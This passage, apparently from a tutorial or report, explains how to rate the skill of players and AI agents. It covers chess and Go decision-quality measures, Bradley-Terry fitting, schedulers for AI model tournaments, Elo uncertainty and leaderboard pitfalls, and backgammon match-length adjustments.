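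To get from two parameters to one rating, Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, calculated the average error AE that a player with a given s and c would make on a fixed set of positions. A straight line through the results for levels 2200 to 2700 gives the intrinsic performance rating, or IPR:

**IPR = 3571 − 15,413 × AE**

Players rated 2400 have an average error of 0.0749, which converts to a rating of 2417. An error of zero converts to 3571, but that rating represents perfect agreement with Rybka 3 at this search depth. Today's engines are rated above 3600, according to the University at Buffalo notes.

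Regan calculates the error bars from the spread of errors the model predicts for the analysed moves, then widens them by a factor of 1.4 because early tests showed they were too narrow. The model treats every move as an independent decision, although real players make plans that span several moves. For the 2400 level, with 20,277 moves, the estimate is 2422 and the 95% range is 2381 to 2464. Estimates from single matches are much less certain. Fischer's 680 analysed moves in the 1972 world championship give him a rating of 2650, with a range of 2434 to 2867, and Spassky's give him 2643. The two players' moves, more than 1,300 in total, therefore put them seven points apart, give or take about 280. The results of their 20 games give a more precise estimate of the gap, about 90 points, give or take roughly 110.

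The stronger case for rating moves is that it allows comparisons between players who never met. Players rated 2600 in the late 1970s had an IPR of 2647, compared with 2611 for players with the same rating in 2006–2009. Regan and colleagues conclude that ratings did not inflate over those 30 years, which would be hard to establish from game results alone. They also used the method to compare Canadian ratings with FIDE's.

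### Difficulty predicts errors better than skill

An engine's rating of a move is only an estimate, and it may rate one move above another even though both lead to the same result. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, avoided this problem by studying only positions with six or fewer pieces. Computers have solved all of these positions by working backwards from the end of the game, and tables called tablebases list each position's result under perfect play. A blunder is then any move that turns a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

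The researchers took 24.6 million such decisions from amateur games on an internet chess server and 880,000 from tournament games between top players. They measured a decision's difficulty by the share of legal moves that were blunders, which they called its blunder potential. To compare predictors, they assembled 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Blunder potential alone predicted blunders with 73% accuracy, and adding what the opponent could do next raised this to 75%. Accuracy was 55% using only the two players' ratings and 53% using only the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to the difficulty measures didn't improve on 75%.

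Among amateur chess players rated 1200 to 1800, raising the blunder potential (the share of available moves that are blunders) by 0.2 increased the error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90% of the available moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were. A raw error rate can therefore depend more on the situations an agent faces than on its skill. Outside chess, a surgeon who accepts the hardest cases may likewise make more errors than a less able colleague.

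Skill predicts blunders better once the position is fixed. For 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 blunders, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, and ratings and time together did so with 63%. In most settings, though, nobody has thousands of records of different agents facing the same decision.

Anderson and colleagues also found a simple formula that roughly fits the error rates. If a position has a safe moves and b blunders, and the player is k times as likely to pick any given safe move as any given blunder, then

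P(blunder) = b / (k × a + b)

The best fit is k = 15 for the amateurs and k = 100 for the tournament players. When half the moves are blunders, amateurs should blunder about 6% of the time and tournament players 1%. The odds of choosing a safe move are k × a/b, which is the Elo formula for an agent against a task, with k as the agent's strength and b/a as the task's. On that scale the two groups are 400 × log10(100/15) = 330 points apart. This gap applies to avoiding a blunder on one move and does not directly measure the odds in a full game.

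### Measuring progress in Go

The same approach works in Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, had a superhuman program choose its own move in each of 1.3 million positions faced by Korean professionals, then compared the chance of winning after its move and after the human's. The professionals' moves lowered the chance of winning by an average of 3.5 percentage points relative to the program's, and half of them lowered it by less than 1.7 points. Their play improved after October 2017, when open-source programs let them examine the reasoning behind a move. They appear to have learned less from seeing only the moves of AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a former world champion in March 2016.

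*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. Its Decision Quality Index is 100% minus the winning chance a move loses compared with the move preferred by KataGo, a superhuman Go program. A move that lowers the chance of winning from 54% to 51% scores 97%. Average quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Elo ratings measure only the gaps between players, so an improvement shared by everyone could easily leave them unchanged.

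Professionals now study with programs like KataGo, so they might score better by copying the evaluator. Shin and colleagues tested this by looking only at moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and found a similar improvement. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position never seen before, so memorisation can't explain the whole rise. The tests don't rule out the possibility that players absorbed the program's blind spots along with its strengths.

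Measuring a move's loss in winning chances rather than centipawns also accounts for how much the loss matters in that position. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of AI chess commentary, explains that giving up 100 centipawns in a level position can turn a draw into a loss, while giving up the same amount in an overwhelmingly won position changes almost nothing. The study therefore converts centipawns into winning chances before it labels a move good or bad. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that this conversion depends on the engine.

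### A rating gap as a sum of small arrows

These measures suggest an answer to the common objection that skill has too many parts for one rating to describe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives this answer in his short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Mr. Humman, a club chess player, insists that he and the stronger Mr. Neumann merely have different strengths. Another character, Tessa, asks him to imagine every possible chess position and the chance that each man would choose each legal move in it. For each position, she draws a small arrow pointing towards the player whose move would probably be better, with its length showing by how much. Perhaps 90% of the arrows point towards Neumann. The rating gap is one large arrow that summarises the small ones, weighted by how often each position arises when the two men play.

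In symbols, let v(m) be the value of move m, and let p_N(m) and p_H(m) be the chances that Neumann and Humman play it. The arrow for a position is

arrow = Σ [p_N(m) − p_H(m)] × v(m)

summed over the legal moves, and the large arrow is the weighted average over positions. On this account a single number can be useful even though nothing in a player's head corresponds to it. It only has to predict results, and it will do so if the small arrows mostly agree.

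The 90% figure is invented, but Anderson and colleagues found real cases in which stronger players blundered more. This happened in a few of the most common endgame positions, while in many others stronger players blundered less, and in several skill made no difference. In the examples they give of stronger players blundering more, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so a deliberate sacrifice can't explain the errors. The transitivity tests described later check whether such exceptions are common enough to make a rating unreliable.

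The blog post *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025) criticizes both the values and the weights. One engine may estimate that a move loses 30 centipawns and another that it loses 50, and either estimate may change after a longer search. Except in endgames and forced checkmates, there is no agreed answer to check these estimates against. A move's value also depends on the opponent. Elite players sometimes prepare an opening that loses 30 centipawns because they expect the opponent not to know it. A move that loses against perfect play can even be better than one that wins, if the win requires a queen sacrifice followed by a long sequence that the player will probably get wrong.

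The weights are a problem because good players influence which positions arise. It hardly matters if Neumann plays Humman's favourite opening badly, since he can choose another one. He only has to play well against it. A move's quality therefore depends partly on what it leads to, and comparing the two men's choices in a fixed list of positions misses this. Regan and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own method, which measures how well players handle the problems they face but not how difficult they make the game for their opponents.

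apriiori accepts that Elo ratings and engine scores work most of the time, and that a large rating gap does indicate a difference in skill. The dispute is about whether move quality can explain that gap. It can, if we define the value of a move differently. Suppose Neumann and Humman each play the same opponent, and there are no draws. For every position, let V be the chance that Humman would win from there against this opponent. At the start, V is Humman's ordinary win rate, say 50%. Now let Neumann play instead. Each of his moves raises or lowers V. The opponent's moves leave it unchanged on average, because V already takes the opponent's habits into account. At the end, V is 1 if Neumann has won and 0 if he has lost. The changes caused by his moves must therefore add up, on average, to his win rate minus 50%. If they add up to 20 percentage points, he wins 70% of his games, which corresponds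 to a gap of 147 points.

With these values, the small arrows add up exactly to the difference in results, and both a well-aimed trap and a good choice of opening earn credit. However, the values depend on the opponent and on Humman's way of playing out the game, so they no longer measure objective quality. An ordinary engine score, which ignores who is playing, can be used as a substitute. It is good enough to separate players who are far apart in skill, but least reliable for close rivals who prepare for each other.

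Much real-world action has no opponent, which weakens the objection about traps but strengthens the point about steering. A manager who keeps a spare supplier may never face the crisis that another manager handles brilliantly. Scoring only their responses to crises would favor the second manager, so decision scores should also cover the choices that led to a situation.

### The world has no engine

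Regan and Haworth argue that their method could transfer to any setting where the options have well-defined values and an authority understands those values better than the agents do. Few real decisions meet these conditions. Unlike a chess player, a shop manager has no complete list of options and may overlook the best one. The person judging a business decision also often knows things that the agent could not have known, whereas a chess or Go engine evaluates the same position the player sees.

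Suppose agent A runs a vending machine and can order extra stock for a street festival. The order will earn $500 if the weather stays dry, which has an 80% chance, and lose $1,000 if it rains. The expected gain is 0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $1,000 = $200, so ordering is the right choice for an agent that wants to maximize its average profit. One time in five, though, the order will lose money, and an agent that ordered nothing will get a better result. A results-based rating uses only the actual gain or loss, even though the quality of the action depends on the expected gain of $200.

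With no engine to supply the estimate, there are four main substitutes.

**Hindsight** takes the least effort, since the evaluator grades the decision after seeing what happens. Grading by the result would mark A's order as a mistake whenever it rains, and even careful judges tend to think better of a decision that turned out well. It is safer to hide the outcome and give the judge only the records that A had at the time. Hindsight is still useful across many decisions because it can show that the 80% estimate was wrong. If it rains at half of all festivals, the order has an expected loss of $250, and an agent with good records should have known that.

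**Expert panels** can grade a decision before anyone knows how it turned out, much as a Solitaire Chess column assigns points to each plausible move. Experts can also estimate how hard a decision was, though imperfectly. When Anderson and colleagues showed chess players two endgame positions and asked in which one White had blundered, the players were right 69% of the time, against 79% for the algorithm. A panel's greater weakness is that its members may share mistaken conventions. Go professionals studied one another's games for decades before 2016, with little measurable improvement in their moves. A panel of them would probably have approved many choices that KataGo scores poorly. Panels are better at catching clear errors than at ranking good options. Similarly, *Hallucinations on the Board* drops borderline moves from its scoring because human annotators often disagree with the engine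 about them, often for sound practical reasons.

**Simulation** comes closest to an engine. An evaluator copies the vending business on the day of the decision, runs the copy to the end of the year with and without the order, and compares the average final balances. If luck gives the final balance a standard deviation of $2,000, detecting a $100 difference at two standard errors takes about 3,200 runs of each option. Using the same weather and customers for both options can greatly reduce that number. The result also depends on who manages the rest of the year, since a large order may be wise only if the manager can resell surplus stock. And a simulation can only be as accurate as its assumptions about suppliers and customers, which are often uncertain.

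**A stronger AI model** can read the record, propose alternatives and estimate their value for far more decisions than a panel could review. But it is hard to show that the model is stronger at this kind of decision. People trust chess and Go engines to judge moves because the engines beat everyone. A model that grades business decisions needs a comparable track record, based on actual results, of running businesses well or predicting which decisions will succeed. Without one, its grades are only opinions, subject to the same biases that AI judges show when they compare finished work.

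### Judging an agent better than the evaluator

Shin, Kim and Kim argue that a program no better than the player can't judge the player's decisions with any authority. Regan and Haworth's work suggests that this is too strict. They put the strength of Rybka 3, at the depth they used, between 2650 and 2700, about level with the best players in their sample. Yet by its evaluations, players rated 2700 still had a lower average error than those rated 2600. Even an evaluator no stronger than the players can examine every option equally thoroughly, and its mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of moves, so it can rank the agents correctly without being right about every decision.

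These advantages disappear if the agent is much better than the evaluator. The formula for converting errors into ratings gives its top score to an agent that always agrees with the evaluator. If a better agent finds a good move that the evaluator underrates, the method counts it as an error, so improving beyond the evaluator's level can lower the agent's score. Many professionals found AlphaGo's moves unorthodox, and its victories were what persuaded them to study those moves.

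Learning from examples instead of from an engine doesn't remove the limit. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, trained a neural network on online games to estimate both players' ratings from the moves and clock times of a single game. Its average error was 182 points, compared with 239 without the clock times and 346 for always guessing the average rating. In one fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163, its estimates were 1459 and 1460. The researchers attribute such failures to the small number of very strong players in the data. For an agent better than all previous agents, the data would contain no examples of comparable skill.

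More computing time can help, because a deeper search may show why a strange move works. Later events can also help if enough similar decisions accumulate. But if an agent keeps winning despite poor grades for its decisions, and luck can't explain the wins, the most likely explanation is that the evaluator is wrong.

A rating system can use decision scores without relying on them completely if results limit their influence. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) adds a correction based on the moves to the ordinary Elo update. The system compares each move's centipawn loss with the loss expected from a player of that rating. Once enough evidence accumulates in one direction, it raises or lowers the correction by a fixed amount, and earlier corrections fade with every game. If each game can contribute at most 5 points and 90% of the correction carries over to the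 next game, the total cannot exceed 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 points. Zhou and colleagues report that this system follows changes in skill faster than Elo does. A similar limit would suit real-world decisions. Scores from a panel or an AI model could then help rate a new agent faster, but could not keep its rating far from what its results support.

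## Collecting comparisons and fitting the ratings

Building a rating takes six steps. The organisers choose which agents meet, randomise the tasks and sides, record every result (including ties), fit the ratings, estimate their uncertainty, and set an anchor, which is a fixed reference point for the scale. The steps are the same whether a contest compares finished results or single decisions. The first three deserve the most care because fitting can only partly correct for badly chosen contests.

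### Choosing pairs and recording results

The simplest schedule is a round robin, in which every agent meets every other equally often. The number of pairs rises quickly, from 45 with ten agents to 780 with forty, and many of the contests have a nearly certain winner.

Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe a cheaper schedule, which Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle use to rate 39 AI models on ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. In most of these games, each pair of models starts with a target of 40 games, half with each model in the first seat. Every few minutes, the software refits a Bradley-Terry model to the results so far and calculates q, a measure of confidence that the higher-rated model of a pair really is the stronger one. The target stays the same while q is 0.95 or less. Above that, the share of the target that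 remains is

1 − (20 × (q − 0.95))³

At q = 0.98 this is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, so a target of 100 games falls to 78. A pair that has already played 60 games needs 18 more. If later results lower q, the target rises again.

With this rule the models played 147,015 games instead of 384,200, or 62% fewer. Pairs within 40 points of each other played 96% of the games allowed, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%. To check the rankings, Plomecka and colleagues replayed the rule on an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had met. The rule produced almost the same order from 1,462 of the 6,120 games. They had no complete round robin to replay for the other nine games.

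The rule ends the contests between two agents once it is clear which is better. This works well for ranking them but less well for measuring a large gap, because showing that A is better than B takes far fewer contests than showing whether the odds are 10:1 or 100:1.

The organisers should draw each task at random from the task distribution and give both agents the same one. If the two sides of a contest differ, the agents should repeat it with the sides swapped, because one side can have a large advantage. In Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games between AI models, an advantage of about 82 points. Position can also matter when people judge the agents' work. On the website Arena, visitors vote between two anonymous AI models' answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters favoured the answer on the left in one kind of comparison.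 Arena added a term to the fit to account for that advantage.

Ties should stay in the data as ties, even if the fit counts each one as half a win and half a loss, so that others can refit the ratings with ties handled differently. Each record also needs the date, task, side, judge and exact version of each agent. Without these, nobody can check for the problems described at the end of this section.

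### Fitting three agents by hand

Suppose agents A, B and C run vending businesses, and each pair competes over 30 simulated years. A beats both B and C by 22 to 8, and B beats C by the same score. In total, A has 44 wins, B has 30 and C has 16.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the maximum-likelihood strengths are those at which each agent's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Zermelo's method finds them by repeating one calculation for each agent. For A it is

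new S_A = 44 / [30/(S_A + S_B) + 30/(S_A + S_C)]

where 44 is A's total wins and each 30 is the number of contests against one opponent. Start with every strength at 1. The bracket is then 15 + 15 = 30, so A's new strength is 44/30 = 1.467. The same calculation gives B a strength of 1 and C a strength of 0.533. These values go back into the formula for the next pass.

| Pass | S_A | S_B | S_C | A–B gap | B–C gap |
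|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.467 | 1.000 | 0.533 | 67 | 109 |
| 2 | 1.620 | 0.946 | 0.463 | 94 | 124 |
| 3 | 1.686 | 0.909 | 0.448 | 107 | 123 |
| Final ratio | 4 | 2 | 1 | 120 | 120 |

We can check the final ratio by calculating the expected wins. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A should win 30 × 4/6 = 20 contests against B and 30 × 4/5 = 24 against C, for a total of 44. B should win 10 + 20 = 30, and C should win 6 + 10 = 16.

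Taken alone, a score of 22–8 corresponds to a gap of 176 points. If A were 176 points above B, and B 176 above C, A would be 352 above C, but their direct results also give a gap of 176. The fitted gaps are a compromise, with 120 points between A and B, 120 between B and C, and 241 between A and C. They predict scores of 20–10, 20–10 and 24–6, whereas all three observed scores were 22–8. Luck alone would produce a mismatch at least this large about 15% of the time, so these 90 contests are no reason to reject the model. Every result affects every gap, so if A had done better against C, its fitted lead over B would also have been larger.

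### Weighting different kinds of task

If the contests cover several kinds of task, the kind with the most records dominates the fit. In the project that Plomecka and colleagues describe, the models played 29,932 games of poker and 8,838 of chess, so poker would have had more than three times the influence of chess. Each result therefore counts for 1/N, where N is the number of results from that game, so that all ten games carry the same total weight.

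Equal weights are still a choice about the task distribution. Five of the ten games are board games with nothing hidden, so skill at such games determines half of the combined rating. For real work, weights can match how often each situation arises. In the earlier example, A did better in quiet years and B in disrupted ones. If the organisers ran half their simulations in disrupted years, A would appear 35 points weaker than B. If only one real year in ten is disrupted, weighting the results to match would restore A's 108-point lead.

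### When to update and when to refit

Elo's update rule uses each result once, in the order the results arrive. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) treats Elo and Bradley-Terry as essentially one model fitted in two ways. The main practical difference is that the order of results affects an Elo update but not a fit to the whole record. Suppose agents A and B start with equal ratings, K is 20, and A wins the first ten contests and B the next ten. Updating after each contest leaves B 68 points ahead, while a fit to all 20 results gives them equal ratings.

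Which answer is right depends on whether the agents changed. If B is a person who learned the job halfway through, its recent wins are better evidence of its current skill. If both are unchanged AI models, the order is arbitrary and B's lead is an error. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives this as a reason for switching to a single fit. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site now called Arena, had the complete history of votes, and most of the models did not change. Its ratings had varied considerably under the update rule, and the single fit made them more stable.

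Updating ratings after each result remains useful when agents change or when nobody holds the full record. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) show in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that each Elo update is a step of online gradient descent, a small move towards ratings that would have predicted the latest result better. With suitable step sizes, Elo's average prediction error over a long series comes close to that of the best fixed set of ratings, even if skills change or the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. This ensures good predictions only if some fixed set of ratings predicts reasonably well.

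A third option is to treat each version of an agent as a separate competitor and fit all the ratings together. This works well for AI models with dated releases. For a company, the versions might be successive management teams.

### How K changed the answer in Generals.io

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, entered an AI agent in the public rankings of Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. The agent played for two months without changes. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly standings.

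They then recalculated everyone's Elo rating from the 173,776 ranked games played in the period, starting all 14,616 players at 1500. To estimate the uncertainty, they drew 62 days at random from the 62 in the record, allowing repeats, and recalculated all the ratings. They did this 20,000 times and counted how often some other player was rated at least as high as the AI agent.

| K | Recent games a rating reflects | AI agent's lead | Chance that another player was rated at least as high |
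|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 40 | 154 | 0.3% |
| 20 | about 20 | 137 | 6% |
| 40 | about 10 | 156 | 25% |

The lead is similar in every row, but the evidence for it differs. With K at 40, a rating mostly reflects a player's last ten or so games, and among more than 14,000 people, somebody is likely to be on a winning run. Counting only rivals with at least 100 games lowers the 25% to 11%.

For an agent that did not change, a large K discards good evidence, so K = 10 is the most reasonable of the three settings. However, the human players may have improved over the two months, which is a reason for some updating. Direct results do not depend on K. The agent beat the player the community regards as its best ever by 189 games to 67, which corresponds to a gap of 180 points.

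### Every agent has to win and lose

A fit gives finite ratings only if, for every way of dividing the agents into two groups, at least one agent in each group has beaten an agent in the other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits this condition to Zermelo and to a 1957 paper by Ford. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) describes it as a diagram with an arrow from the winner of each contest to the loser. Finite ratings exist if you can get from any agent to any other by following the arrows.

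If two groups of agents never compete with each other, the results can determine ratings within each group but not the gap between the groups. If they do compete and one group wins every contest between them, the best-fitting gap is infinite. The same problem arises with a single agent that never loses. Suppose D joins the vending contests and beats C 20 times out of 20. Raising D's rating always makes that record slightly more probable, so no finite rating is best. An agent that never wins has no best finite rating either, because a lower one always fits better.

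A single loss would fix this, and so would a tie counted as half a loss. Otherwise, the usual remedy is a penalty for extreme ratings, which the DeepMind and Kaggle scheduler uses. If D and C were the only two agents, that penalty would put them about 460 points apart after 20–0 and about 780 after 200–0. These gaps are finite, but they depend on the size of the penalty as much as on the results.

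A lower bound is more informative. If D's true win rate were below 86%, it would have less than a 5% chance of winning 20 out of 20, so the gap is probably at least 317 points. Straka and colleagues similarly give a lower bound of 79% for their agent's win rate against an older program, Human.exe, which it beat 13–0. That corresponds to a gap of at least about 230 points, with no upper limit.

### How many contests a gap needs

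For two agents that meet directly, a short formula gives the approximate standard error of the gap, the typical size of the error that luck causes. A win rate p observed over n contests has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p changes by a small amount, the gap changes by 173.7 / (p(1 − p)) times that amount, where 173.7 is 400 / ln(10). Multiplying the two gives

**standard error of the gap = 173.7 / √(n × p × (1 − p))**

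| Win rate | Gap | Standard error after 100 contests | Contests for a standard error of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 35 | 100 |
| 76% | 200 | 41 | 137 |
| 91% | 400 | 61 | 305 |
| 99% | 800 | 175 | 2,500 |
| 99.9% | 1,200 | formula fails | 25,000 |

A 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The Generals.io agent's 180-point lead over its best-known rival has a standard error of 25, so the range is roughly 130 to 230. Real-world records are usually much shorter. If a lawyer has won 15 of 30 comparable cases against one rival, the estimated gap between them has a standard error of 63 points. If the true gap between two agents is 20 points, they need about 1,200 contests before the gap equals two standard errors.

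The problem is worse for a far stronger agent because almost all the information is in its losses. An agent with a true win rate of 99% has a 37% chance of winning 100 contests in a row, which leaves its estimated rating without an upper limit. If it loses exactly one, the estimated gap is about 800 points. The formula's symmetrical range is misleading here, and an exact calculation gives a 95% range of about 500 to 1,440 points. A hundred direct contests therefore can't support a claim that an agent is 1,200 points ahead. Even a thousand can't, because an agent that far ahead would lose only about one of them on average.

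Using intermediate opponents greatly reduces the number of contests needed to measure a large gap. Suppose A is 1,200 points above D, with B and C between them at 400-point intervals. The weaker agent in each neighbouring pair then wins often enough to be informative. About 900 contests for each of the three pairs, or 2,700 in all, give the gap between A and D a standard error of 35. Matching A and D directly would take about 25,000 contests to achieve the same precision. Adding more intermediates doesn't always help, because each link adds error. For a fixed total number of contests, the best spacing is a little over 400 points. The reduction in contests depends entirely on the assumption that gaps add along the chain, which is least certain for gaps this large.

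The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate uncertainty in the ratings of a whole pool. The analyst draws contests at random from the record, allowing repeats, until the new list is as long as the original, and then refits the ratings. After repeating this several hundred times, the analyst takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates for each rating. To compare two agents, the analyst calculates the gap between their ratings in each refit instead of checking whether their separate ranges overlap, because the two ratings share part of their error.

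Contests affected by the same luck should be drawn together, as Straka and colleagues did by drawing whole days. Treating them as independent makes the ratings look too certain. The DeepMind and Kaggle scheduler counted each game between two-player teams as four results. In simulations of one such word game, this raised the share of supposedly settled pairs that were in the wrong order from 0.26% to 1.68%. Counting each day in a year of vending as a separate contest would be a similar mistake, because one good location affects every day.

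### Setting the anchor

The choice of anchor does not affect predictions, but it can make individual ratings look more or less certain. Wu and colleagues give an example from a survey that collected 750 comparisons of online activities during the pandemic. Their software fixed the score of the first activity on the list, virtual meetings, at zero. Only eight comparisons included it, so its distance from the other activities was very uncertain, which gave all the other scores wide error ranges. Setting the average score to zero instead confined most of the uncertainty to virtual meetings. Wu and colleagues prove that this choice gives the smallest total variance.

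For the vending contests, an agent that does nothing would be a poor zero point if it loses nearly every contest. It is better to fix the average rating of a well-tested group and report the do-nothing agent's rating on that scale.

The average rating of the whole pool moves when agents join or leave, so a lasting scale needs an anchor group that doesn't change. Plomecka and colleagues keep the average rating of 15 unaltered models at its original value each time new models join. Organisers can do this with AI models whose files they can store, but not with people or companies, because they won't stay the same for long enough.

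### Drift, chosen opponents and selective entry

Drift happens when the agents, tasks or judges change while the ratings treat them as constant. An agent's results against the same opponents may then change over time, so the simplest check is to fit the earlier and later contests separately. LMSYS found a possible case when it began rating two versions of the AI model GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. People may have preferred the older version, but the voters or their questions could also have changed, and the older version had left the site before newer rivals arrived. LMSYS brought the older version back to compare the two directly, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

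Agents that choose their own opponents or tasks can raise their ratings without becoming more skilled. For example, if A competed with B only in quiet years, it would appear 147 points better, even if the two were level over a typical mix of years. The warning sign is that an agent's results consistently differ from its predicted scores depending on who or what it faced, especially if it does worse in contests that the organisers assigned. Tang and colleagues show that, with uneven pairing, Elo can rank two agents in the wrong order even after unlimited contests, and even if the better agent does at least as well as the other against every opponent. Random pairing prevents this particular error.

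Selective entry means recording only the best results. Suppose a company tests ten identical versions of an agent, each in 100 contests against an equal opponent, and publishes the highest rating. Luck alone will make that rating about 53 points too high on average. With 1,000 contests each, the error falls to about 17 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises Chatbot Arena for letting some companies test several versions privately and publish only one score. In its simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

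A rating inflated in this way tends to fall when the agent faces new contests. Under Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, companies can still test several unreleased versions, but scores from these tests stay preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the public release. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has started. Real-world records rarely have such rules. An investment firm can open ten funds, close the worst nine and advertise the tenth, so anyone rating the firm needs a list of every fund it opened.

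## Allowing for luck, length of contest and unequal resources

Even a complete and honest record measures agents only under the conditions in which they competed. Two agents can be 28 points apart in a short contest and 650 apart in a long one, although neither acts any better in the long one. Giving the weaker side extra money or time can close either gap. Ratings from different contests are therefore comparable only after adjusting for length, luck and resources.

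### How a small edge grows

Suppose agents A and B run vending businesses and face the same series of decisions. A's choice earns $10 more than B's on average, but luck makes the difference vary from one decision to the next, with a standard deviation of $100. A's edge is therefore 0.1 standard deviations. If the luck follows a bell curve, A does better on a single decision 54% of the time.

Over n decisions, A's average lead is n × $10. If the luck in each decision is independent of the rest, good and bad luck partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the lead grows only to √n × $100. Measured in standard deviations, the average lead is

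z = 0.1 × √n

and A's chance of finishing ahead is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Decisions | A's average lead | Standard deviation of the lead | A finishes ahead | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $100 | 54% | 28 |
| 25 | $250 | $500 | 69% | 140 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 84% | 290 |
| 400 | $4,000 | $2,000 | 98% | 650 |

A's skill is the same in every row, but the gap grows approximately with the square root of the contest's length, so making the contest four times as long roughly doubles the gap. On the bell-curve scale that Elo first used, this relationship would be exact, and the last gap would be 566 points.

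This pattern requires independent luck. Suppose instead that the luck in any two decisions has a correlation of 0.01, because the two machines stand in different places and a good location helps a little every day. The average lead in standard deviations is then

z = 0.1 × √n / √(1 + 0.01 × (n − 1))

Luck that affects every decision lowers A's chance of being ahead from 84% to 76% after 100 decisions, and from 98% to 81% after 400. At 400 decisions, this cuts the gap from 650 points to about 260. Extra decisions don't average out this luck, so A's chance can't rise above 84%, or 290 points, however long the contest lasts. Comparing the agents at several locations helps more than adding days at one.

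A single decisive event also limits the gap. If 30% of years bring a flood or a lawsuit that settles the result at random with even odds, A's score over 400 decisions falls to 0.7 × 97.7% + 0.3 × 50% = 83%, a gap of 280 points. Even if A won every year without such an event, its score would be only 85%, a gap of about 300 points.

### How a backgammon server adjusts for match length

Backgammon players have dealt with this problem for decades. Their game combines skill with dice, and they usually play matches to an agreed number of points, so a rating system has to treat a quick one-point match differently from a long one. Goulding (1984), in *Backgammon Ratings*, describes a solution by Larry Kaufman, a chess master who also advised the United States Chess Federation on ratings. The First Internet Backgammon Server, or FIBS, later adopted Kaufman's approach. Its formula for the stronger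 player's chance of winning is

**P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D × √N / 2000))**

where D is the rating gap and N is the number of points needed to win the match. When N is 25, √N is 5, and this becomes the ordinary Elo formula. In a one-point match the same gap counts for only a fifth as much. According to the table on the website Backgammon Galore, a player 200 points ahead should win 56% of one-point matches, 63% of five-point matches and 76% of 25-point matches. FIBS can therefore give each player a single rating that covers every length of match.

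The vending example predicts the square root in the FIBS formula if luck is independent from point to point. An edge that wins 54% of one-point matches is worth 28 ordinary Elo points. The FIBS formula multiplies this by 5 for a 25-point match and by 10 for a 100-point match, which gives 140 and 280. The bell-curve calculation gave 140 and 290.

Points in a real match are not independent, though. Some wins count double or triple, and a player can use the doubling cube to offer to double a game's stakes, so one lucky game may decide most of a match. Kalinyaprak's *FIBS formula question/comment* (1998), a newsgroup discussion, includes a test by Jim Williams on about 40,000 FIBS matches between experienced players. Williams fitted N separately for each match length and got 1.6 for both one-point and three-point matches and 2.1 for five-point matches, each with a standard error of about 0.25.

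For a player 200 points ahead, these values mean a 57% chance in a one-point match and 58% in a five-point match. The formula predicts a much larger rise, from 56% to 63%. Gary Wong, who had found a similar value for one-point matches, attributed the difference to the doubling cube and the double wins. David Montgomery thought a three-point match must take more skill than a one-point match, since it always contains a full game and usually many other decisions. He suspected that most people play three-point matches badly. Either way, the formula's error lets strong players inflate their ratings by playing one-point matches against weak opponents.

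FIBS players also found an extreme case, the "99-in-1" match. Two players agree to play to 99 points, then keep doubling the stakes until the first game is worth 128, so that one game decides the match. They are in effect playing a one-point match, in which the formula gives a favourite with a 200-point rating lead a 56% chance of winning, but because the match is nominally to 99 points, the formula predicts 91%.

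Chess federations avoid the conversion by keeping separate ratings for classical, rapid and blitz games, as Timothy Chow mentions in MK's *Circular Circus* (2023), a later newsgroup discussion. Chow adds that match length may change how people play, since they may tire in a long match or take it more seriously than a short one. A formula that adjusts only for luck would miss both effects.

Luck also affects the ratings. Zare and Stocks (2001), in *Ratings*, calculated that the rating of a FIBS player whose skill never changes will fluctuate around its correct value with a standard deviation of about 42 points. It will be more than 97 points too low 1% of the time. An error of 100 points takes about 121 five-point matches to shrink by half. Playing longer matches hardly changes the size of these fluctuations, because FIBS also multiplies the points at stake by the square root of the match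 length.

### Measuring how much luck a game contains

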